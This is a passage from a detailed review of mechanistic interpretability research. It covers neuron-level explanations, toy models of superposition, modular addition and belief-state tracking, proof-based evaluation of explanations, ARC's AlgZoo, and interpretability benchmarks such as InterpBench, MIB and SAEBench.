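Even if single neurons are readable, an explanation may need a lot of them. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose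 about twentyfold. This suggests that complete explanations will get longer as models grow, and that the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues needed may not be typical, though it doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about what individual neurons mean.

Studying neurons also leaves out part of the model. A transformer passes information between layers in the *residual stream*, a list of activations to which each layer adds its results. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), a coauthor of the VPD work, argues that features do overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. The model used for VPD has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer but only 768 entries in its residual stream. If Linsefors is right, one could interpret the MLP layers neuron by neuron but would still need directions, and a method for finding them, to interpret the residual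 stream.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Since they need neither labels nor a trained dictionary, neurons are a reasonable first thing to try and a baseline that any new SAE should beat.

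This later work suggests that Open Philanthropy was right to prefer methods unlike SAEs. Weight decomposition was the kind of alternative it had in mind, and VPD avoids feature splitting, at least in small models. Open Philanthropy did not anticipate that researchers would return to interpreting neurons directly. Its guide lists several kinds of matrix factorization as ways to find features, but not this approach. A proposal to interpret neurons could have met the eligibility criterion, because neurons, unlike an SAE's features, don't depend on a dictionary size, but it might not have seemed new.

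The case for outside funding may also be stronger than it was in early 2025. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that the team had shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had already given basic SAE research a lower priority. If large companies focus on near-term uses, more of the slower research into what a model's basic parts are will depend on smaller companies, universities and grants.

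## Toy models for interpretability

Researchers first tried weight decomposition on *toy models*, simplified networks that each capture one aspect of how large language models work. Most are very small and learn from made-up data. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted two kinds of project on toy models, each with its own eligibility criterion.

In the first kind, researchers build a toy model to explain something puzzling inside language models. Proposals had to name the phenomenon and explain clearly why it is important to understand. Suggested topics included which properties of the data cause feature splitting, and whether a model that performs a task from examples in its prompt is learning the task or only recognizing one it learned in training.

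In the second kind, researchers reverse engineer a small trained network, meaning they work out its whole algorithm. The network had to be tractable but also informative, meaning likely to teach people something new about how networks work internally. A network that doubles its input is tractable but teaches nothing, while a frontier model is informative but not tractable.

Open Philanthropy preferred that both kinds of work connect to language models. Work on a phenomenon should eventually apply its insights to a real language model, and a reverse-engineered network should at least be related to one.

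### Storing more features than dimensions

The best-known toy model of a phenomenon concerns superposition, in which features overlap because a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

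Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. The features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, much as most text does not mention Martin Luther King. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by feature importance.

Given two equally important features and a single dimension, the network can store only the first, with $W=(1,0)$, or both in opposite directions, with $W=(1,-1)$. In the second case, if only the first feature is on, $h=1$ and the network computes (1, −1), which ReLU turns into the correct answer (1, 0). If only the second is on, $h=-1$ and the answer is again correct. If both are on, they cancel out, and the output is (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), a squared error of 2.

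Whether superposition helps depends on how often both features are on. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and $b=0$. Ignoring the second feature gives an average loss of $p$, and storing both gives $2p^2$. At $p=0.05$ the losses are 0.05 and 0.005, so superposition is ten times better. At $p=0.8$ they are 0.8 and 1.28, so ignoring a feature is better.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then −0.5, so each active feature subtracts 0.5 from the other two, an effect called *interference*.

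| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active. Without ReLU, even a single active feature would cause an error of 0.5. The linear networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for comparison never used superposition.

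"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained with five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbors in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive (about 0.31), and removing it requires a negative bias $b$. The switch from one arrangement to another was abrupt.

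Superposition depends on training settings as well as sparsity. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which used a later version of the toy model with 1,000 features, reports that frequent features were better represented. It also reports that weight decay, which pushes weights to stay small during training, changed the degree of superposition.

### A network that adds by rotation

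The standard example of full reverse engineering is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, where the count restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 30 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network turns addition into rotation. It places each number on a circle, at the angle $w_k a$ for the number $a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. Going past 113 completes $k$ full turns, so the wrap-around takes care of itself. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs on one circle, their sum belongs at the angle $\alpha+\beta$. The attention and MLP layers find that position by the identities

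$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

One circle would be enough in principle, but it would barely separate neighboring answers. With $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number up scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.0, because the cosines all equal 1 at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

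Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account in four ways:

- The weights and activations were periodic. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the table that converts input numbers into activations used only six to any extent, and the later layers used five of those.
- The map from neurons to scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The activations along them matched the sums predicted by the identities, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained.
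- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores did serious damage, while removing everything else *lowered* the loss by 70%.

The last test is the most convincing because it shows that the parts left out of the explanation slightly harmed the network's performance. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output instead made the network do worse than random guessing. Few explanations of language models have passed a comparable test.

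The explanation also accounted for a pattern in training called *grokking*. The network soon got all its training examples right but failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the five frequencies worked on their own and found that the rotation mechanism had been growing gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorized answers. According to Barez and colleagues, a later account of grokking as competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit correctly predicted two new effects, which is good evidence that the account does more than describe what had already been observed.

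It took a great deal of manual work, though, and the measures of progress apply only to this task and can't predict when the sudden improvement will come.

### A wider range of solved networks

So many researchers have tested methods on the modular addition network that Open Philanthropy worried about overfitting to it and its close relatives. A method that looks for periodic patterns would do very well on this network but might be useless elsewhere. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the modular addition work to other mathematical groups and described the Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found some transformers solve modular addition with a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles reading a clock, and others with a less familiar one called "Pizza".

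Open Philanthropy therefore wanted solved networks with many internal structures. One target was finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read an input. An automaton can tell whether a string of ten bits has an even number of ones by switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. A transformer processes the bits in parallel and may take a shortcut, such as counting the ones and checking whether the total is even.

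Another target was Boolean circuits, which are built from operations such as AND and OR. They raise the question of whether a network can also *compute* in superposition, performing more operations than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a network that has to compute the AND of many pairs of inputs. It cites a theoretical result that the number of features a layer can store is exponentially larger than the number of computations it can perform, so a large model should be under strong pressure to fit its computations into few neurons.

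The 100-function network that researchers used to test weight decomposition seemed to compute in superposition, since it had only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues, who introduced it, already suspected that it might not. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that part of each input leaked into the other outputs through a connection around the neurons. The network did better than expected by exploiting that leak, and its advantage vanished when they removed it.

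Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the toy model by removing the leak and training the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The choice of power can change which solution has the lower loss. For example, if a network can either get one function right and another wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.75, the squared errors add up to 1 and 1.13, respectively, which favors ignoring one function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, which favors sharing capacity between both.

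The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each function had a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. When the researchers moved the activations of one codeword onto the neurons of another of the same length, the network's strongest output switched to the second function every time. The codewords and three numbers were enough to rebuild a network with 1.13 times the original's loss, compared with at least 26 times for solutions without superposition. The researchers could not fully explain the remaining gap, but the network is now a much better test for decomposition methods.

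### Tracking beliefs about a hidden state

Open Philanthropy also suggested reverse engineering small models that perform Bayesian updates, which means revising probabilities as evidence arrives. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, had trained transformers on text from *hidden Markov models*, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. To predict the next token as well as possible, a reader has to keep track of the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

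$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the sequence gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the next token is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also 1, it must be the random bit, so the third token is certainly 0.

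If the second token is 0 instead, the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The reader's prediction is the same as before the first token, but the reader now knows that the random bit can't come next. Belief states therefore contain more than the prediction for the next token.

For another process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the beliefs and found the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point. In a third process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of this process matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) far better than distances between predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

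This showed what the network represented but not how it computed it, and Open Philanthropy wanted the missing mechanism. Part of it appeared the day before the call. The update rule uses the previous belief at every step, while attention looks at all the earlier tokens at once. According to Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, attention makes a separate correction for each token, as if it were the only one, and adds them up:

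$$P(S_d)+\sum_{s\le d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-P(S_d)\big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state after $d$ tokens and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. In the example above, after two 1s, this sum gives a probability of 2/3 that the fixed 0 comes next and 1/3 that the random bit does, though the correct probabilities are 1 and 0. The attention layer therefore produces a distorted version of the beliefs, and the MLP layer after it removes almost all of the distortion. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the distorted fractal and the attention pattern in detail. In one network, a token's influence fell by 45% with every step back. They studied one family of processes, and their account of attention is more complete than their account of the MLP layer.

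*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory describes an ideal predictor and doesn't specify how a network will generalize to sequences absent from its training. Scale is another problem, because twenty independent yes-or-no variables have over a million joint states, and a model can't give each its own dimension. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that a model needs only about 20 dimensions if it tracks the variables separately, and predicts that frontier models will be under extreme pressure to do so.

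### Judging an explanation by the proof it allows

Once researchers have solved several networks, they need a way to compare how well they understand each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed using an explanation of a network to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof shorter, because it shows which cases don't need to be checked. Open Philanthropy wanted people to test this idea on newly solved networks.

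Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so between a 40 and a 39, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention.

The obvious proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages over its inputs. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them, so those don't need to be checked. A third proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The table gives the average accuracy that each proof guarantees.

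| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs need more understanding but guarantee less, because the proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. The quality of the explanation also matters for proofs of the same length. The third proof's guarantee fell from 70% to 35% without one trick that relies on knowing which parts of the network barely vary. The same kind of proof also tended to guarantee more in networks whose attention fitted the explanation more closely.

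This is hard to scale because a proof must allow for the worst case. If a network has 100 errors of at most 0.01 each, they can add up to 1, though if their signs are random the total will usually be around 0.1. A proof has to assume the total is 1 unless it can show that the errors partly cancel, and there may be no short way to show that. In these networks, bounding the errors in each matrix separately gave a total orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Errors can build up in far more places in a language model.

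The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, funded this research but considers proofs about large networks unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes to assume that errors are unrelated unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. On the largest-number network, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but such an estimate can be wrong if someone has overlooked a pattern.

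ARC measures the quality of such an explanation in bits of surprise. In its example, a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible input combinations counts as a coin flip that came out TRUE, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, lowers the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise about the output.

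### Networks with a few hundred parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It accepts an explanation only if someone can use it to estimate the network's accuracy from the network's structure, without testing the network on examples.

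The best-studied task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The network reads one number at a time and updates its neurons. With two numbers and two neurons, it has 10 parameters, and ARC could write down a perfect version by hand:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}x_0\\-x_0\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}h_1+\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\-x_1\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

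For the inputs 3 and 5, $h_1$ is (3, 0) and $h_2$ is (2, 0). For 5 and 3, $h_2$ is (0, 2). So the first neuron is active at the end if the first number is smaller, and the second neuron is active if the second is smaller. The trained network works the same way but balances the two inputs only to within about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, and ARC considers this network fully understood.

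ARC more or less understands the next network, which has 32 parameters and handles three numbers. The one after that has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, handles sequences of ten numbers, and reaches 95.3% accuracy. Five of its neurons have clear roles. For example, one holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another compares the latest number with the maximum of a sequence that leaves one number out. These ideas were enough to design by hand a different network with 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not work out, and it had no adequate way to handle the errors in its approximations.

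ARC challenged others to use this network's structure to estimate its accuracy as closely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. At least one reader tried to interpret an AlgZoo model in a LessWrong comment. ARC has since made the comparison with sampling central to its research, partly because it is relevant to estimating outputs too rare to sample.

This standard is unusually strict. Someone who wants to detect lies or remove a dangerous skill needs to understand one part of a model well, but doesn't need to predict the model's accuracy without running it. The 432-parameter network is therefore weak evidence against practical interpretability, but much stronger evidence that we won't soon understand a whole language model, which can easily perform the same task and many others.

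### Whether the results transfer

The usual objection to toy models is that researchers design them to produce the expected result. Elhage and colleagues, for example, chose data with sparse, independent features for their superposition networks. They wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks, and they suspected that the geometric shapes were partly a quirk of their setup.

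The later research on neurons gives the objection some support. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition to explain why neurons respond to unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now finds that most neurons in one language model have one main function. This doesn't refute the toy model, because its compressed layer $h$ has no activation function and resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Linsefors still expects features to overlap in the residual stream. The toy model showed that superposition can happen and under what conditions, but not where in a language model those conditions hold.

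Findings from toy models of modular addition have carried over to language models somewhat better. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which suits the kind of calculation the toy models use, and Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models also use trigonometry for ordinary addition.

The best evidence that findings from toy models transfer to language models concerns belief states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on long sequences made up of two or three different letters. The sequences came from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study, and the language models had to work out the process from the prompt alone. Linear probes could then read the belief state from the activations, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting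 this part of the activations with the appropriate belief state left the predictions about as good as before, while overwriting it with an unrelated one made them much worse. This is a success for the toy models because the theory had specified in advance what to look for.

But the prompts were 20,000 tokens of random-looking letters, and the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well. On some processes, the smallest model did no better than a rule that uses only the last letter. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) came closer to ordinary language by hiding a variable with eight states in readable text. A model trained on that text tracked a noisier version of the ideal belief.

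Belief states are harder to find when researchers haven't deliberately put them in the model. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for them in pretrained language models, using a method that had worked on a toy model. Many patterns can look like a belief state by chance, so the search required evidence from both prediction and intervention, which only one cluster of features had.

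## Interpretability benchmarks

Researchers used many different tests to support their explanations of toy models. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) thought this lack of a common standard had long held interpretability back. The field had not agreed on how to measure progress or on what counts as evidence for a claim about a model's internal computation.

The result of even a simple test can depend on how researchers run it. To find out whether a component matters, they often remove it by setting its output to zero or to its average. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input, and a later layer adds that 5 to its result. The component looks essential when it is set to zero, because every answer changes, but irrelevant when it is set to its average, because nothing changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found such tests highly sensitive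 to seemingly insignificant choices. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit (the part of the network said to perform the task).

Open Philanthropy hoped that benchmarks would give interpretability researchers a common measure and a target, as they had for researchers working on AI capabilities. It suggested two ways to create them. Researchers could argue for an intermediate goal, on theoretical grounds or because some application needs it, and turn it into scored tasks. Or they could build networks that carry out a known algorithm and challenge others to recover the algorithm.

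This area has no eligibility criteria. It has two nice-to-have criteria, which apply only to networks with a known algorithm. The network's internal structure should be as realistic as possible, and so should its algorithm. Open Philanthropy admitted that realistic algorithms are hard to choose, since nobody knows which ones real networks use.

### Swapping activations between runs

Many of these benchmarks rely on *interchange interventions*, which copy activations from one run of the network into another to test whether they hold a particular variable. In an example from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and that certain activations hold the carried digit.

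1. Run the algorithm and the model on 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the algorithm carries a 1 and gets 42.
2. Run both on 30 + 47. Since 0 + 7 = 7, the algorithm carries a 0 and gets 77.
3. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25 again, but force the carried digit to 0. The answer is now 32.
4. Run the model on 17 + 25 again, but overwrite the chosen activations with their values from 30 + 47.

If the model now also answers 32, that supports the hypothesis. If it still answers 42, the chosen activations probably don't control the carried digit, or another part of the model makes up for the change. If it answers 77, the chosen activations probably hold the whole answer.

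Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the algorithm $A$ and the network $N$ agree after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf 1\big[A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)=N_{H\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the input whose answer is tested, $s$ is the input that supplies the new values, $X$ is the algorithm's variable, and $H$ is the matching set of activations. One advantage over setting activations to zero is that the network produces the new values in $H$ on some input.

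### Building networks with a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) turned this test into a way of training networks. They released 86 small transformers whose circuits they had chosen and therefore knew. For 85 of these, they started from short programs that an existing tool, Tracr, can compile into transformer weights. A compiled transformer certainly runs the program, but unlike in a trained one, most of its weights are zero and none of its features overlap.

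Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new transformer to match each compiled one. They paired every attention head and MLP layer that the program uses with a component of the new network, and left some of the new network's heads unpaired. The training had three objectives:

- The new network should give the right answers without any intervention.
- Swapping the activations of a paired component should have the same effect in both networks.
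- Swapping the activations of an unpaired component should not change the answer.

Gupta and colleagues added the third objective to an older method. They found that without it, components outside the intended circuit affected the output. To see how this can happen, suppose the algorithm is $3x+2$ and the network adds up the outputs of three components. The paired component computes $3x+2$, and the two unpaired ones compute $x$ and $-x$. The last two cancel, so the network meets the first two objectives. But if $x$ is 1 and the unpaired component that computes $x$ gets its value from a run where $x$ is 4, the answer changes from 5 to 8.

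InterpBench then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, performed best. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of EAP-IG, a much faster method that estimates the effects of those interventions from gradients (how much the output would respond to small changes). ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing ($p\approx0.0004$), although the two had looked about equally good in an earlier comparison without reliable ground truth.

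The way the networks were built may have influenced this ranking, though. Their gradients were unusually small, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every swap. Small gradients put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage. EAP, a simpler version of EAP-IG, did poorly on InterpBench but was competitive on ordinary language models in MIB. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on large models either. EAP's results are a reason to doubt this claim, although nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models.

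Open Philanthropy objected that InterpBench favors methods that assume each step of an algorithm has its own component in the network. This is true in InterpBench, so a method can get a perfect score by naming the right components. If a single attention head instead computed both the carried digit and the last digit of a sum, someone would have to separate the two computations inside that head. A method that could do this would get no credit for it on InterpBench.

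Open Philanthropy wanted benchmark builders to impose as little structure as possible on each network. It also suggested training each network on many algorithms at once. Gupta and colleagues had already listed similar changes as future work. However, the less structure the builders impose, the harder it is for them to be sure that the network uses the algorithm in the answer key.

### Finding circuits and variables in ordinary models

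The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) mostly uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. In the first of its two tracks, a method has to find the circuit for a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions.

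To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside it with activations from a different input, such as one with other names, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. If $m$ is the strength of that preference, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}.$$

For example, if $m$ is 5 for the whole model, 4 for the circuit and 1 when everything has been replaced, then $f=0.75$. A bigger circuit usually does better, so MIB measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One of its two scores is the average distance between $f$ and 1, so a perfect score is zero.

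EAP-IG did best overall. On the task with Mary and John, it scored 0.03 with GPT-2 (lower is better), compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits. Surprisingly, it often beat the much slower method of swapping each connection in turn and measuring the exact effect. With the small model Qwen 2.5, EAP-IG scored 0.02 and the slower method scored 0.49. Mueller and colleagues ran the slower method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. The slower method would also rate two connections as unimportant if either one were enough to produce the answer, because removing only one has no effect.

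The second track involves finding which activations hold a given variable, and uses interchange intervention accuracy as the score on most tasks. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| What the method may choose from | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable (DAS) | 77% | 75% | 54% |
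| Individual entries of the activation | 66% | 68% | 47% |
| Latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 58% | 64% | 38% |
| The whole activation | 46% | 53% | 35% |

DAS predictably does best, since it trains its directions to maximize this same accuracy. Comparing SAE latents with individual entries is more informative, because the same procedure selects from both. The latents do worse on all three variables, even though the SAE took a lot of extra training.

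The low scores for the carried digit are harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues note that the methods may have failed to find it, or the model may add numbers without using a carried digit. A benchmark of this kind tests a method and a hypothesis about the model together, so it helps to also test methods on networks with a known algorithm.

MIB was the basis for a competition later that year. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. In the track on variables, nonlinear methods improved results substantially. These gains warrant the same caution as gains from nonlinear probes.

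### When several explanations pass the same test

A more basic objection is that more than one explanation can pass all of these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check whether either input is 1 while the other is 0.

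They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also worked in the other direction, starting with just two algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

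These networks are tiny, and a language model has to use its capacity for far more than one logical function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines real models and reports that a model often has alternative circuits for low-confidence answers, but less often for high-confidence ones. So the problem also occurs in larger models, but the XOR network probably exaggerates it.

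One reply, which Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable, is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. This works best if competing explanations lead to the same predictions, but they may not. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An auditor who has to report how a model makes decisions could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which defensible choices they made.

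Another reply is to make the tests stricter, but even requiring the smallest circuit doesn't always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the behavior perfectly, and so does one with only B. These two circuits are equally small.

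Interchange interventions distinguish between the candidate circuits. If the network receives the input 0 but A is set to 1, the value A has on the other input, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains.

The 159 perfect matches in the XOR network do not contradict this, because they came from a different test. Méloux and colleagues intervened only on the neurons that an explanation assigned to a variable, whereas the researcher in the example with A and B also intervenes on the parts that the explanation leaves out. InterpBench's third training objective has a similar effect, since it removes the spare pathways that would allow a second circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward stricter tests of this sort, or requiring an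 explanation to meet several criteria. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders

An SAE is supposed to find a model's features, but nobody has a list of those features to check its results against. Researchers therefore usually judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. This measure can be very misleading. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with only one active latent, without explaining anything about the model.

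*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) scored over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Four of the measures cover reconstruction, feature absorption, how well a few latents can identify a known concept, and whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it activates. The other four test whether changing some latents affects only the intended concept. In one of these, RAVEL, the researcher tries to make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city without changing its answer about which language is spoken there.

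SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries from general to specific, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but scored highest on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. They were also the only design that generally separated concepts better as the dictionary grew. In other designs, a bigger dictionary improved reconstruction but often made concepts harder to separate.

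Most of SAEBench's measures don't closely resemble practical uses of SAEs. Unlearning comes closest, but Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets to be tested. Karvonen and colleagues also report that methods without SAEs did better on several of the tasks. SAEBench can therefore help people choose between SAEs, but a high score doesn't mean they should use an SAE at all. AxBench tested that more directly, and prompting easily beat SAE steering.

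A year later, one of SAEBench's creators tested its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Chanin checked whether the same SAE gets the same score twice, whether scores improve as an SAE trains, and whether scores match the truth when it is known. For the last check, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a newer benchmark with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features.

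Two measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed badly. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong feature, for example gender when it should identify a profession, and tests whether removing a few latents fixes the problem. TPP tests whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with how many of the true features an SAE had captured.

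Two of the Matryoshka SAEs' five wins were on these measures, so the case for these SAEs is weaker than it looked, though they still lead on absorption and RAVEL. The most reliable measure was a newer one based on the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores distinguished them better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Chanin points out that passing these checks doesn't prove that a measure works on a real language model, where the true features are unknown.

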